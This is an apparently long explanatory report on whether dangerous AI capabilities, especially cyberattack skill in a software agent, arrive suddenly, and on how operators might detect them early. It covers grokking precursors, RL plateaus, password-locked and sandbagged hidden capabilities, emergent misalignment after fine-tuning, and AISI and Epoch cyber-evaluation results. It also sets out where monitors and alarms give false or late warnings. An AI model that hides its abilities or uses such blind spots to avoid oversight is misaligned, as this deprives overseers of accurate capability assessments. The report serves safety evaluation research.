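Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, grouped unseen examples by their correct answer. The *inter/intra-class distance ratio* (ILDR) is the average squared distance between the groups' centres divided by the average squared spread within the groups. It rises when examples with the same answer cluster together. The alarm goes off when ILDR exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

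*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) adapts its signal from a model of earthquakes. Parameters whose gradients exceed a high threshold pass part of them to their neighbours on a random graph, which can push those neighbours over the threshold too and start a cascade. Wang compares models of different sizes and fits the growth of the largest cascade to N^D, where N is the number of parameters. Independent random gradients give a D of 1. In networks learning modular addition, D falls from above 1 to below 1 at the point of grokking.

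| Signal | Runs | Warning before grokking | Networks that never grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect | 27 that grokked, on two tasks | 200 to 112,000 steps in 26 runs, none in one | No count of alarms |
| Spectral entropy | 10 on addition, 10 on permutations | 1,020 steps on average for addition; alarm came first in only 5 permutation runs | Entropy collapsed in a network of another design |
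| ILDR | 8 on multiplication | 950 steps on average, from 500 to 1,300 | Not tested |
| Gradient-cascade dimension | Addition networks of six widths | Grokking and non-grokking groups differed 100 to 200 epochs earlier | D stayed above 1 |

The spectral-entropy experiment includes a clear false alarm. Truong and colleagues found that their transformers grokked at an average entropy of 0.609. They also trained a simpler network, without attention, in which entropy fell far below that level, from 0.76 to 0.15, yet its accuracy on unseen problems stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

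An operator also couldn't have known the 0.609 threshold in advance, because it is the average entropy at the grokking step. The permutation task gave a different value, 0.655. Truong and colleagues used the distance from the threshold to forecast when each run would grok, with an average error of about 4%, but they measured that error immediately before grokking. For forecasts in general, they recommend a margin of 6,000 steps either way, in runs that averaged about 14,000 steps.

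ILDR consistently gave early warning of grokking in the eight main runs, while an alarm based on the size of the parameters was late every time. But the amount of warning depended on how much data the network had. The ILDR alarm came 3,400 steps before grokking when the network trained on 20% of the multiplication table, and 500 steps before at 30%. At 40% it came 500 steps after grokking, and at 50% it coincided with it. The lack of warning at 40% and 50% is partly due to the alarm rule, which takes its baseline at step 3,000, when those networks were already about to grok.

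The time between the ILDR alarm and a useful ability also varied widely. In another five runs, Golwala measured accuracy 200 steps after the alarm and found that it ranged from 7% to 99%. Since ILDR requires unseen examples with known answers, an operator who could calculate it could also test the ability directly.

Wang compared networks that grokked with networks that didn't, which makes the early difference in D more credible as a warning. But calculating D requires models of several sizes, and D's fall through 1 is visible only when the runs are aligned by the epoch at which each one grokked. An operator with a single agent doesn't have the other models or know that epoch.

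### Forecasts for individual runs

Howe argues that researchers should judge warning signals as forecasts, by giving a date with a margin of error and counting false alarms in networks that cannot acquire the ability. The work is a single-author preprint, and its language-model forecasts concern one ability with a known mechanism in small models. Even so, Howe's test is much stricter than those above.

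The ability was induction, which relies on two attention heads. The precursor was the first of these to form, the *previous-token head*. The alarm went off when a head in the first layer scored at least 0.10 for attending to the previous token. The ability counted as present when repetition improved the network's predictions by at least 2 nats at two checks in a row.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different seeds on an artificial language with repeated passages. The networks acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the precursor alarm went off 825 to 1,125 steps earlier (median 975). The networks acquired induction in almost the same order as their alarms went off, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

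An alarm based on training loss had the same rank correlation, even though its median lead was only 50 steps and it was sometimes late. Howe also gave this alarm an advantage by choosing the best loss threshold afterwards. It ranked the runs well because it detected the ability as it appeared, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that a signal gives useful warning.

The networks became slightly better at copying repeated passages before the sharp rise. This early improvement had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the time of arrival, so it was essentially useless for predicting timing. That is discouraging for an operator who hopes to use a capability's first weak signs to predict when it will arrive, though the result covers only one simple ability.

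Howe used half the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide. The window contained the arrival time in all 15 of the other runs. Forecasting was fairly easy, however, because the networks were so similar. A fixed forecast at the midpoint of their arrival times would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps.

The more impressive results came from settings that Howe had not used to develop the rule. The window contained all 10 arrival times with wider networks and less repetition, and 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. Howe publicly committed to the rule before running either test, but these results don't replace independent replication.

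The precursor also appeared before induction in larger models trained by other developers, across seven public series of checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families. At a billion training tokens, for example, OLMo-2 had the precursor but not yet the ability. These checkpoints give some support for the order of events, but they can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs because they include only one run for each configuration.

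### A precursor with another use

Howe counted false alarms in 15 networks that would never acquire induction. Ten were trained on the same language without repeated passages, and five had only one layer, which is too few for induction. The precursor alarm did not go off in any of them. Howe had expected some false alarms, but in this language the current token was enough to predict the next one, so a previous-token head was useful only when passages repeated.

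Howe then designed a trap language in which the previous token also affected the next one. The head now helped with ordinary prediction, whether or not the network could learn induction. The precursor alarm went off in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning induction.

The previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying each produced false alarms in the trap language when used alone. The remedy was to require both signals at the same check. Together they gave no false alarms in the ten blocked networks, and a median lead of 1,900 steps in the trap-language networks that did acquire induction. Early copying had given no useful date in the first experiment, but here it helped to separate networks that were learning induction from those where the head had formed for another purpose.

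The same problem could easily arise with the software agent. Suppose an internal component for mapping computer networks always forms before the agent becomes able to carry out an attack. The agent would also need that component for ordinary maintenance, so an alarm based on it alone might go off in every agent that became good at its job.

Across all the experiments, suitably designed alarms gave no false alarms in 33 blocked networks. If those networks were a random sample, this would rule out only false-alarm rates above about 9%. At that rate, an operator watching 20 independent signals would have an 84% chance of at least one false alarm, and each false alarm might lead to a month of testing.

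### When the training recipe changes

Howe also analysed 466 grokking runs on arithmetic and handwritten digits. For the digits, a monitor that combined several measurements gave a median of 10,400 steps' notice with few false alarms. Howe had developed it on ordinary training runs, and it failed on runs with a changed training procedure that broke the usual link between parameter size and the time of grokking. The new procedure disrupted the measurements that had kept false alarms low. An alarm based only on parameter size also failed, giving a median of zero steps' notice.

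A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave advance warning under the changed procedure, but it was prone to false alarms on other data. Howe got better results by combining the probe with a range of parameter sizes taken from earlier work on how grokking happens, instead of a range fitted to the monitoring data. This version gave 12,400 steps' warning and missed no runs. The improvement depended on understanding the mechanism behind grokking, and an operator would usually lack that understanding for a skill such as attacking a computer network.

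Signals that don't need labelled examples, such as spectral entropy, can also be misleading. One spectral probe seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice, but it gave false alarms when Howe repeated the test on fresh runs. It had mostly been detecting Howe's change to the training procedure. If a developer changes the software agent's fine-tuning data every few weeks, a monitor could give false alarms for the same reason.

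### How often to check for a precursor

Howe's original rule added 975 steps to the time of the alarm. It broke down when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, since either change more than doubled the gap between precursor and ability. The ratio between their arrival times was more stable. Across 80 runs, the median gave

$$t_{\text{ability}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{precursor}}$$

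Howe then tested a range based on this ratio at a new learning rate, and it contained all five arrival times.

Suppose a precursor first becomes detectable at update 101. If the rule holds, the ability should arrive near update 120. An operator who checks every 25 updates will check at 100, too early to detect the precursor, and next at 125, about five updates after the ability has arrived. If the operator checks every 10 updates instead, they will find the precursor at 110 and have about ten updates left to respond.

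The 1.19 figure is a median, however. Howe's forecast range runs from 1.11 to 1.36 times the precursor's time, which puts arrival anywhere from update 112 to update 137. At the early end, an operator who finds the precursor at 110 has only two updates left. To be safe over the whole range, the checking interval τ and the response time r, both measured in updates, must satisfy

$$\tau + r \le 0.11 \times t_{\text{precursor}}$$

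If the response takes five updates, the operator has to check at least every six.

An operator can't assume that this rule holds for a deployed system. It describes one ability in small networks, and Howe doesn't know why the ratio has this value or whether it would be the same for other abilities and architectures. For most dangerous capabilities, researchers don't know of a precursor. Even if they found one, measuring its ratio and false-alarm rate would take many training runs, including some in which the capability can't form. Howe acknowledges that developers of the largest models typically have only one run, and none in which the capability is blocked.

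The rule also counts from the start of training, which is ambiguous for an agent that has already been trained. Suppose the agent's model went through 100,000 updates before release, and the precursor appears at the 101st update of fine-tuning. The rule predicts the ability about 19 updates later if the count starts with fine-tuning, but about 19,000 updates later if it includes all training. Howe's networks learned from scratch in one continuous run, so the experiments can't show which count is right.

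Saved notes and new tools involve no training updates, so neither the rule nor the commutator defect on the original training data would detect them.

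## Sudden gains from fine-tuning, memory and tools

A deployed system can gain a dangerous capability abruptly in three ways. Further training can teach the model something new. A very small amount of training can unlock an ability the model already had but didn't show in tests. A saved note or a new tool can supply the last missing part of a task. The distinction matters to the software agent's operator because good testers could find an ability before release only if it already existed.

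### Reinforcement learning from near zero

Developers often train agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt gets the same failing score, the usual methods have no better attempts to reinforce. A model can therefore go a long time without progress on a hard task, then improve quickly once it starts to succeed.

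*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied this with DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems. In one group, taken from an old computer game, the model has to write a program, in an invented language, to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers chose a type of puzzle that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never solved, even with 128 attempts per puzzle. When they gave credit only for fully correct programs, the model made no progress in training.

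They then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with almost no programs fully correct. After they switched back to all-or-nothing credit, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

A tester who tried each of the 100 test puzzles once would probably have scored the model at 0 or 1 throughout those 450 steps. The developer would have had better information, because reinforcement learning samples the model repeatedly. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 attempts. A pass rate of 0.5% gives about four successes per step, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% would have shown up in the training logs within a few steps.

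The partial score rose hundreds of steps before the jump, but it would be an unreliable warning, because on a harder type of puzzle it also rose and then levelled off, and the model never learned to write a fully correct program. Earlier training on pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the target puzzles, while training on equally difficult number puzzles did not. A developer would therefore have to know which tasks resemble a network attack to judge whether fine-tuning brings a model closer to being able to carry one out.

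In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. The model could then also solve 60–70% of problems that combined skills it had only practised separately, up from nearly zero. An operator could have noticed this change from the jump in the training score, even though no one had trained the model to combine the skills.

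Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, give a mathematical explanation for such plateaus. They analyse a simplified model that has to carry out L steps in the right order and gets credit only for the final answer. Let Δ be how much more probability the model gives to the correct next step than to an irrelevant one. Ignoring lucky guesses,

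$$\text{success rate} \approx \Delta^{L}, \qquad \text{learning signal} \propto \Delta^{L}(1-\Delta)$$

For a 20-step task, the learning signal at Δ = 0.9 is about 25,000 times as strong as at Δ = 0.5. All-or-nothing marking here determines how fast the model learns, so success on single steps also stalls and then accelerates. Re-scoring the answers with a continuous metric wouldn't remove this jump, unlike the one in the earlier p^k argument, where the marking only made smooth improvement look sudden.

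Adding easier tasks to training can replace the plateau with steadier progress, because practice on short tasks improves the steps that longer ones need. Huang and colleagues tested this by training language models to multiply numbers of different lengths. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model practised on every length from three to nine digits, it learned them roughly in order of difficulty. When training included only three, six and nine digits, progress plateaued for a long time between lengths, and the nine-digit score stayed at zero for all 1,000 training steps.

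They tested the models every 25 steps. When trained only on three-digit or four-digit numbers, the same model passed 90% within 100 steps, so they could measure it at most four times during the climb.

Training from a very low start doesn't always produce a jump. *PIPer* (2025) reports that a model trained to write software setup scripts improved steadily from almost zero over the first training steps. The reward was a graded score, so the model got some credit for early progress. This is consistent with Huang's explanation. The software agent would be more likely to jump if the developer rewarded only completed jobs and a network attack were much harder than its usual work.

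### First successes that may be luck

Some reported jumps occur on individual problems. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 maths problems and looked for those that went from unsolved to solved. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of a fixed number of attempts was correct.

This definition can produce a jump even when the model has learned nothing. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so the problem is almost as likely to be labeled solved as unsolved. The results suggest that this happened often. In one continuation of the training run, an average of 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, while 116 went from solved to unsolved. In another, the averages were 118 and 103.

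Zhu and colleagues found a possible precursor in the failed attempts. On problems that the model later solved, it tended to be less certain about what to write in the first fifth of its answer than in the answer as a whole. This signal is attractive as a warning because an operator could measure it on an attack that the agent has never completed. But a difference between two groups of problems doesn't establish how often the signal would give a false alarm on a single problem.

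### Abilities the model already has

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or mainly brings out existing ones. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeded rose early in training and then levelled off, while the success rate on single attempts kept rising. The paper concludes that training first unlocked dormant abilities and then made the model use them more reliably. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, in a mathematical model of this kind of training, an answer that starts at exactly zero probability can never appear.

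That is a weak limit in practice, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text. Even on Sun's robot puzzles, the model may have had a tiny chance of success at the start. It is more useful for an operator to ask whether testers could have found the ability with reasonable effort.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) measured that effort in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

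On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the locked capability. Recovery on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, took a few hundred examples. Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even when each had a different password.

This would be a serious jump for a deployed agent. One demonstration adds almost nothing to training compute and needn't change the programming score, so neither kind of trigger would fire. More reassuringly, training on subjects the researchers had never locked was not an effective way to unlock the locked ones. If that holds more generally, fine-tuning the software agent on maintenance jobs it already does well would be unlikely to reveal a hidden ability to attack networks.

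The remedy is to try the unlocking during the assessment. If testers fine-tune a copy of the agent on a few successful attacks and it then completes new ones, the safety margin was smaller than it looked. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach and a strong one. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports similar results without retraining, but its method needs an honest version of the model for comparison.

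Testers can still miss abilities if they lack good demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used a weaker model's answers as demonstrations, they often recovered only part of the hidden performance. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations worked for code but did poorly on maths, where the locked model was initially too weak to find correct answers.

Naturally hidden abilities may also be harder to unlock. In a simplified experiment, models that learned the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as many examples as models that learned it later. Fine-tuning alone also doesn't measure what a model could do with better tools.

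### When behaviour changes instead of ability

Fine-tuning can also change a model's *propensity*, meaning what it tends to do, without changing what it can do. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. These experiments show that a small amount of fine-tuning can abruptly change a model in ways its developer didn't intend. They don't show a capability jump, because a model that becomes more willing to attack a network hasn't become better at it.

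In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour that, by their account, Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and did get misaligned answers. They also saw a sudden internal change near step 200, but it would have been an unreliable alarm because it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour and didn't recur in later rounds of training.

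Their other results show how easily the training data can produce misleading results. The model seemed to become safe again after only about 40 good examples, and to stay safe when they retrained it on bad advice, but most of this effect disappeared once they made the good answers about as short as the bad ones. The scoring may also have made any jump look sharper than it was, because they counted a coherent answer as misaligned only if another model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100.

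Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tracked when misalignment appeared in larger models. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, consistently became misaligned. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the two copies were about equally aligned until step 8 of 40, by which point the one trained on insecure code had already learned 93% of the coding task. Its alignment then fell sharply.

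They saved a checkpoint only about every five steps, and each step covered 128 examples, so the change could have taken several hundred examples. The timing also varied between seeds. Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 with one seed and up to step 12 with another.

This order of events is a problem for a drift-based trigger. If the operator had monitored skill at the coding task, the trigger would probably have fired early, and testers would have found nothing wrong. After they reset it, the score could have risen little further while the model became misaligned. However, when the model was fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead of code, misalignment appeared much earlier, as the model learned the task, so the same trigger might have worked.

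An alarm based on a broader measure of behaviour would give some warning before alignment deteriorated, but it would also go off when a model changed only its style. Arnold and Lörch broke the behavioural changes into parts in a 2025 study. As Schreiber and Goldstein summarise it, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change and deteriorated last, after style and persona.

It may be possible to predict which questions fine-tuning will affect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. If the software agent's safety depends partly on its refusal to attack networks, the operator needs to monitor that refusal separately, because a skill test won't detect a change in willingness.

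### Notes that complete a task

The software agent can also change without any training. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on tasks that depended on their earlier work. That experience was available as the conversation itself, a memory file, a few retrieved notes, or a script the agent had written and saved. In all four forms, valid experience made the final task possible. One job can therefore supply the missing part of another, as in the 20-step attack that depended on one step.

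Much of the gain disappeared when the stored experience was out of date. In one experiment where the earlier tasks were still in the conversation, agents with valid experience succeeded 97–100% of the time. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. The more often an agent had done something, the more it relied on its experience without checking.

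Testers may underestimate a software agent if its notes describe the company's real network but they test it on a practice network with different addresses and permissions. The notes would be wrong for the test, so the agent might fail an attack that it could complete on the real network. If the pattern in *Experience Rot* carries over, this underestimate would grow as the agent gained experience. To avoid this, the testers would need a close copy of the network that the notes describe.

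Notes on past successes and failures can also change which tools an agent finds. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) gives the example of a request with three parts: a fact about the number 42, some learning resources, and a sentence using the word "excellent". An agent without memory made one broad search of a tool catalogue and found only a dictionary. An agent with notes searched for each part separately and found tools for all three.

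This is one illustrative case, but it shows a gap in rules that call for a new assessment when an operator connects a tool. Both agents had the same catalogue. If the software agent can search a catalogue like this, it might learn to search better and find a scanning tool that was available all along. The rules wouldn't apply because the operator hasn't connected anything new. It would be safer to assess the agent with every tool it could reach, including those it has never used.

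### How agents improve with experience

No public study appears to have tracked a dangerous capability in a deployed agent as the agent learned. The closest evidence comes from agents learning harmless tasks, usually over hours or a few hundred attempts.

The largest such study is *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team. It gave five leading models 134 difficult tasks in areas such as science, software and games, with three 12-hour runs per task. The agents could test their work and get feedback, and an automatic judge recorded their progress at fixed intervals. Averaged over all the tasks, their best score so far followed a smooth curve:

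$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is time spent on the task, S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of S_max, and β controls how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average score for the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point out of 100.

Some individual tasks improved steadily, but others had long plateaus, abrupt breakthroughs or setbacks. The average hides such breakthroughs, much as pre-training loss hides abruptly learned skills. If an agent went from 0 to 100 on one task, the average over 134 tasks would rise by only 0.75 points.

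Studies of agents with longer-lasting memories often plot a running average over all tasks so far, which makes sudden gains harder to see. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of its first 100 tasks and then suddenly succeeds on 80% of the tasks that follow. Ten tasks later, its running average is only about 25%, and after another 90 it is 50%. The graph shows a gradual climb even though the agent changed all at once. The success rate over the most recent 20 tasks would show the change much sooner, though with more random variation.

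*Use and Disuse* (2026) plots such an average over 300 tasks. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) also plots one, on six benchmarks. On two of these, where the system had to predict what it would observe, the best memory designs pulled sharply ahead of the others after roughly 40 tasks. On another, the lead grew gradually. These curves have a point for every task, but on the two benchmarks with the sharp change they measure prediction accuracy, which is quite different from completing an attack.

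In *Darwinian Memory* (2026), agents that operate graphical interfaces improved over five rounds, with occasional small dips. Two of the models gained 24.0% and 29.4% in total. Five measurements are too few to tell a gradual gain from a stepped one.

More memory doesn't always help, so the number of saved notes would be a poor metric to monitor. In *REM* (2026), stored experience helped coding agents of middling ability but made the strongest ones worse, although most of the comparison uses a single run per model. *Memory Tax* (2026) found that the effect of memory varied greatly between kinds of task. Several elaborate memory systems did worse on tool use than simple retrieval of similar past jobs.

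Agents can also learn from one another. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) compared a single agent with a group that shared its memories. The single agent needed 500 questions to reach a success rate of 62%, while the group reached it after 50 questions per agent. If ten copies of the software agent share their notes, a trigger that counts each copy's jobs separately would count only a tenth of the experience that copy can draw on.

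## Dangerous-capability scores of successive frontier models

An operator may also replace the software agent's underlying model with a newer one. There is a public record of this kind of change because government testers and developers publish dangerous-capability results for new frontier models. The record is especially detailed for cyberattacks, where some of the 2026 results surprised even the testers.

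### Steps and completed attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on the network takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to carry it out. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. The seven other models in the comparison, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, averaged 16 steps or fewer.

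The completion rate therefore rose from zero to 30% while the average number of steps rose by 6 out of 32, or 19 percentage points. An operator whose trigger was a five-step rise in the average would have been alerted when switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But the alert would have come at the same time as the ability, so the operator would have needed to test the new model before connecting it.

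Ten attempts per model is also a small sample. Ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%, so Opus 4.6 may have been able to complete the attack occasionally. If the two models were equally likely to succeed, Mythos Preview would have all three successes about one time in ten. The completion results alone are therefore weak evidence of a jump between these two models.

The two scores can be compared using the earlier assumption that every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. The average number of steps completed is then

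$$\sum_{j=1}^{32} p^{j} = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

where p is the chance of success on each step. An average of 16 steps corresponds to p = 0.953 and a completion rate of 22%. An average of 22 corresponds to p = 0.976 and a completion rate of 46%. Both models finished less often than this, which could be chance but might also mean that some late steps are harder than the rest. The calculation is crude, since a real agent can retry a failed step until it runs out of budget.

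A second AISI network, Cooling Tower, shows how a bottleneck can mislead testers. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the office-computing part of the network. Testers could therefore infer little from its score of zero about its skill with industrial equipment or the safety margin for that skill.

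### Ahead of trend in cyber, near trend overall

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the best score has risen linearly by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI progress, used the index to argue against panic over Mythos. According to a summary by clawdbytes (2026), he considered the model on trend with its predecessors.

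Epoch AI reached a different result when it looked only at cyber skills. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Both findings can be true because a broad index averages over many skills. If an index weighted twenty skills equally, and one moved seven months ahead while the others stayed on trend, the average would be only about 11 days ahead. Epoch's general index isn't a simple average, but it also dilutes a jump in one skill. A lead of 11 days would also be lost in the index's measurement error. For the models from o1-mini to o3, the 90% intervals are about 3 to 5 points wide, or roughly two and a half to four and a half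 months of progress at the current rate.

An operator who monitors the general index needs to estimate L, the most that attack skill can rise per point of the index. Suppose the last assessment was six months ago, when both attack skill and the index were on trend. If the index is still on trend but attack skill is now seven months ahead of trend, attack skill has made thirteen months of progress in six. The operator's estimate of L was then too low by a factor of about 2.2, or between 1.5 and 3.2 over Epoch's interval. This error is serious, but a larger safety margin could cover it.

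The cyber index is itself an average. Epoch AI separates finding a weakness in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Its benchmarks mostly measure exploit writing, where the evidence for a large gain is strong. In Anthropic's own tests, earlier models could rarely write exploits that let an attacker run any code they chose, while Mythos Preview often could.

The evidence is less clear for finding vulnerabilities. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but some of the rise may reflect extra effort, because Anthropic had just launched a programme offering up to $100 million in credits for finding them. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false positives. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models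 were already very good at this task. An operator who monitored real-world discoveries could easily mistake an increase in search effort for an increase in model capability.

Anthropic's results on longer attacks show a smaller difference between models. On CyScenarioBench, which tests attacks from start to finish, Epoch AI lists success rates of 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored zero. An operator who had tested only one of those two would have had only a score of zero from which to estimate a trend.

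### Time horizons and their ceiling

Another way to track progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a success rate of 80% and reports a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cyber tasks.

AISI estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether their results were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

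These revisions would have mattered to anyone using the trend to schedule assessments. Suppose the danger line is a horizon four times the agent's present one, or two doublings away. The November estimate puts that line 16 months away, so an assessment after a year seems safe. The February estimate puts it a little over 9 months away, so the agent would cross it before the assessment. The operator's estimate of v, the speed at which the capability rises, was too low by a factor of 1.7 even before the two newer models arrived.

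How far those models exceeded the trend is hard to measure because the test had almost no tasks left that they couldn't solve. The suite's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its token limit. Even a large further improvement would barely change these results. The programming score in the first section saturated in the same way, but this test measures the dangerous skill itself.

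METR, a non-profit research organisation, runs a similar but smoother-looking series for software tasks in general. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 if Mythos Preview is excluded, and every 4 months if it is included. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) also found that new models, including Opus 4.6, were continuing the fast trend of METR's series since 2024. But one new model can't move a fitted trend very far, so the small change in doubling time is only modest evidence that Mythos Preview was on trend. Like any task suite, METR's also can't reliably measure horizons much longer than its longest tasks.

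| Measure | Skills covered | Where Mythos Preview stood |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many kinds | On trend, in Marcus's reading |
| METR's 80% horizon, as fitted by AISI | Software tasks | Shortened the doubling time from 4.2 to 4 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | Mostly exploit writing | About 7 months ahead |
| AISI's 80% cyber horizon | Narrow cyber tasks | Substantially above a 4.7-month doubling |

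The narrower measures depart further from trend, although they use different units and the first entry comes from a secondhand summary. AISI still describes cyberattack skills as increasingly a by-product of general gains in areas such as autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, scores on a monitor of general ability should usually rise when attack skill does, but the ratio between the two can change from one model to the next.

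A smooth trend can also steepen. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. At twice the old rate, the three to six months between Anthropic's scheduled Risk Reports would contain as much progress as six to twelve months did before.

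### A test that went from unsolved to always solved

After models began to complete The Last Ones, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network called Zero Energy. Designers had built a route of weaknesses into the earlier network, but they gave Zero Energy stronger security and no deliberate way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

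On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by an infrastructure fault.

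Chance can't plausibly explain this gap, though it might explain the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Eleven successes in eleven runs imply a success rate of at least 76% with 95% confidence. If Sol had twelve runs and failed them all, its success rate would be at most 22% at the same confidence level. So the completion rate rose by more than 50 percentage points between two models from the same developer.

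The test conditions make it hard to say whether the Astra models had crossed a danger threshold for attacks on well-defended companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no security staff were watching the network, and that some Windows protections were off. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. If Sol was tested in the same way, these conditions don't explain why it failed.

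A continuous score would be harder to construct for Zero Energy than for The Last Ones. AISI could count 32 steps in The Last Ones, the earlier attack, because its designers had planned them. Zero Energy has no planned route, so testers have no complete list of steps to mark before a model finds its own way in. The Astra models also designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier networks.

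Tests of separate skills showed less evidence of such a large change. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The first score could have risen by at most six points, however much better Astra was. The simple average of all three scores rose by just over seven points, so a 5-point trigger on that average would still have fired. But the alarm would not have shown how much performance on a whole attack had changed, and it would again have arrived with the new model.

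Judging by the evasion score, the size of the jump may depend on the target. Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders to avoid. On a network with an alert security team, evasion might be the step that limits both models, and Astra's improvement over Sol could be much smaller. Irregular also found that Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. An operator therefore needs to define the danger threshold for a particular kind of network before deciding whether a new model has crossed it.

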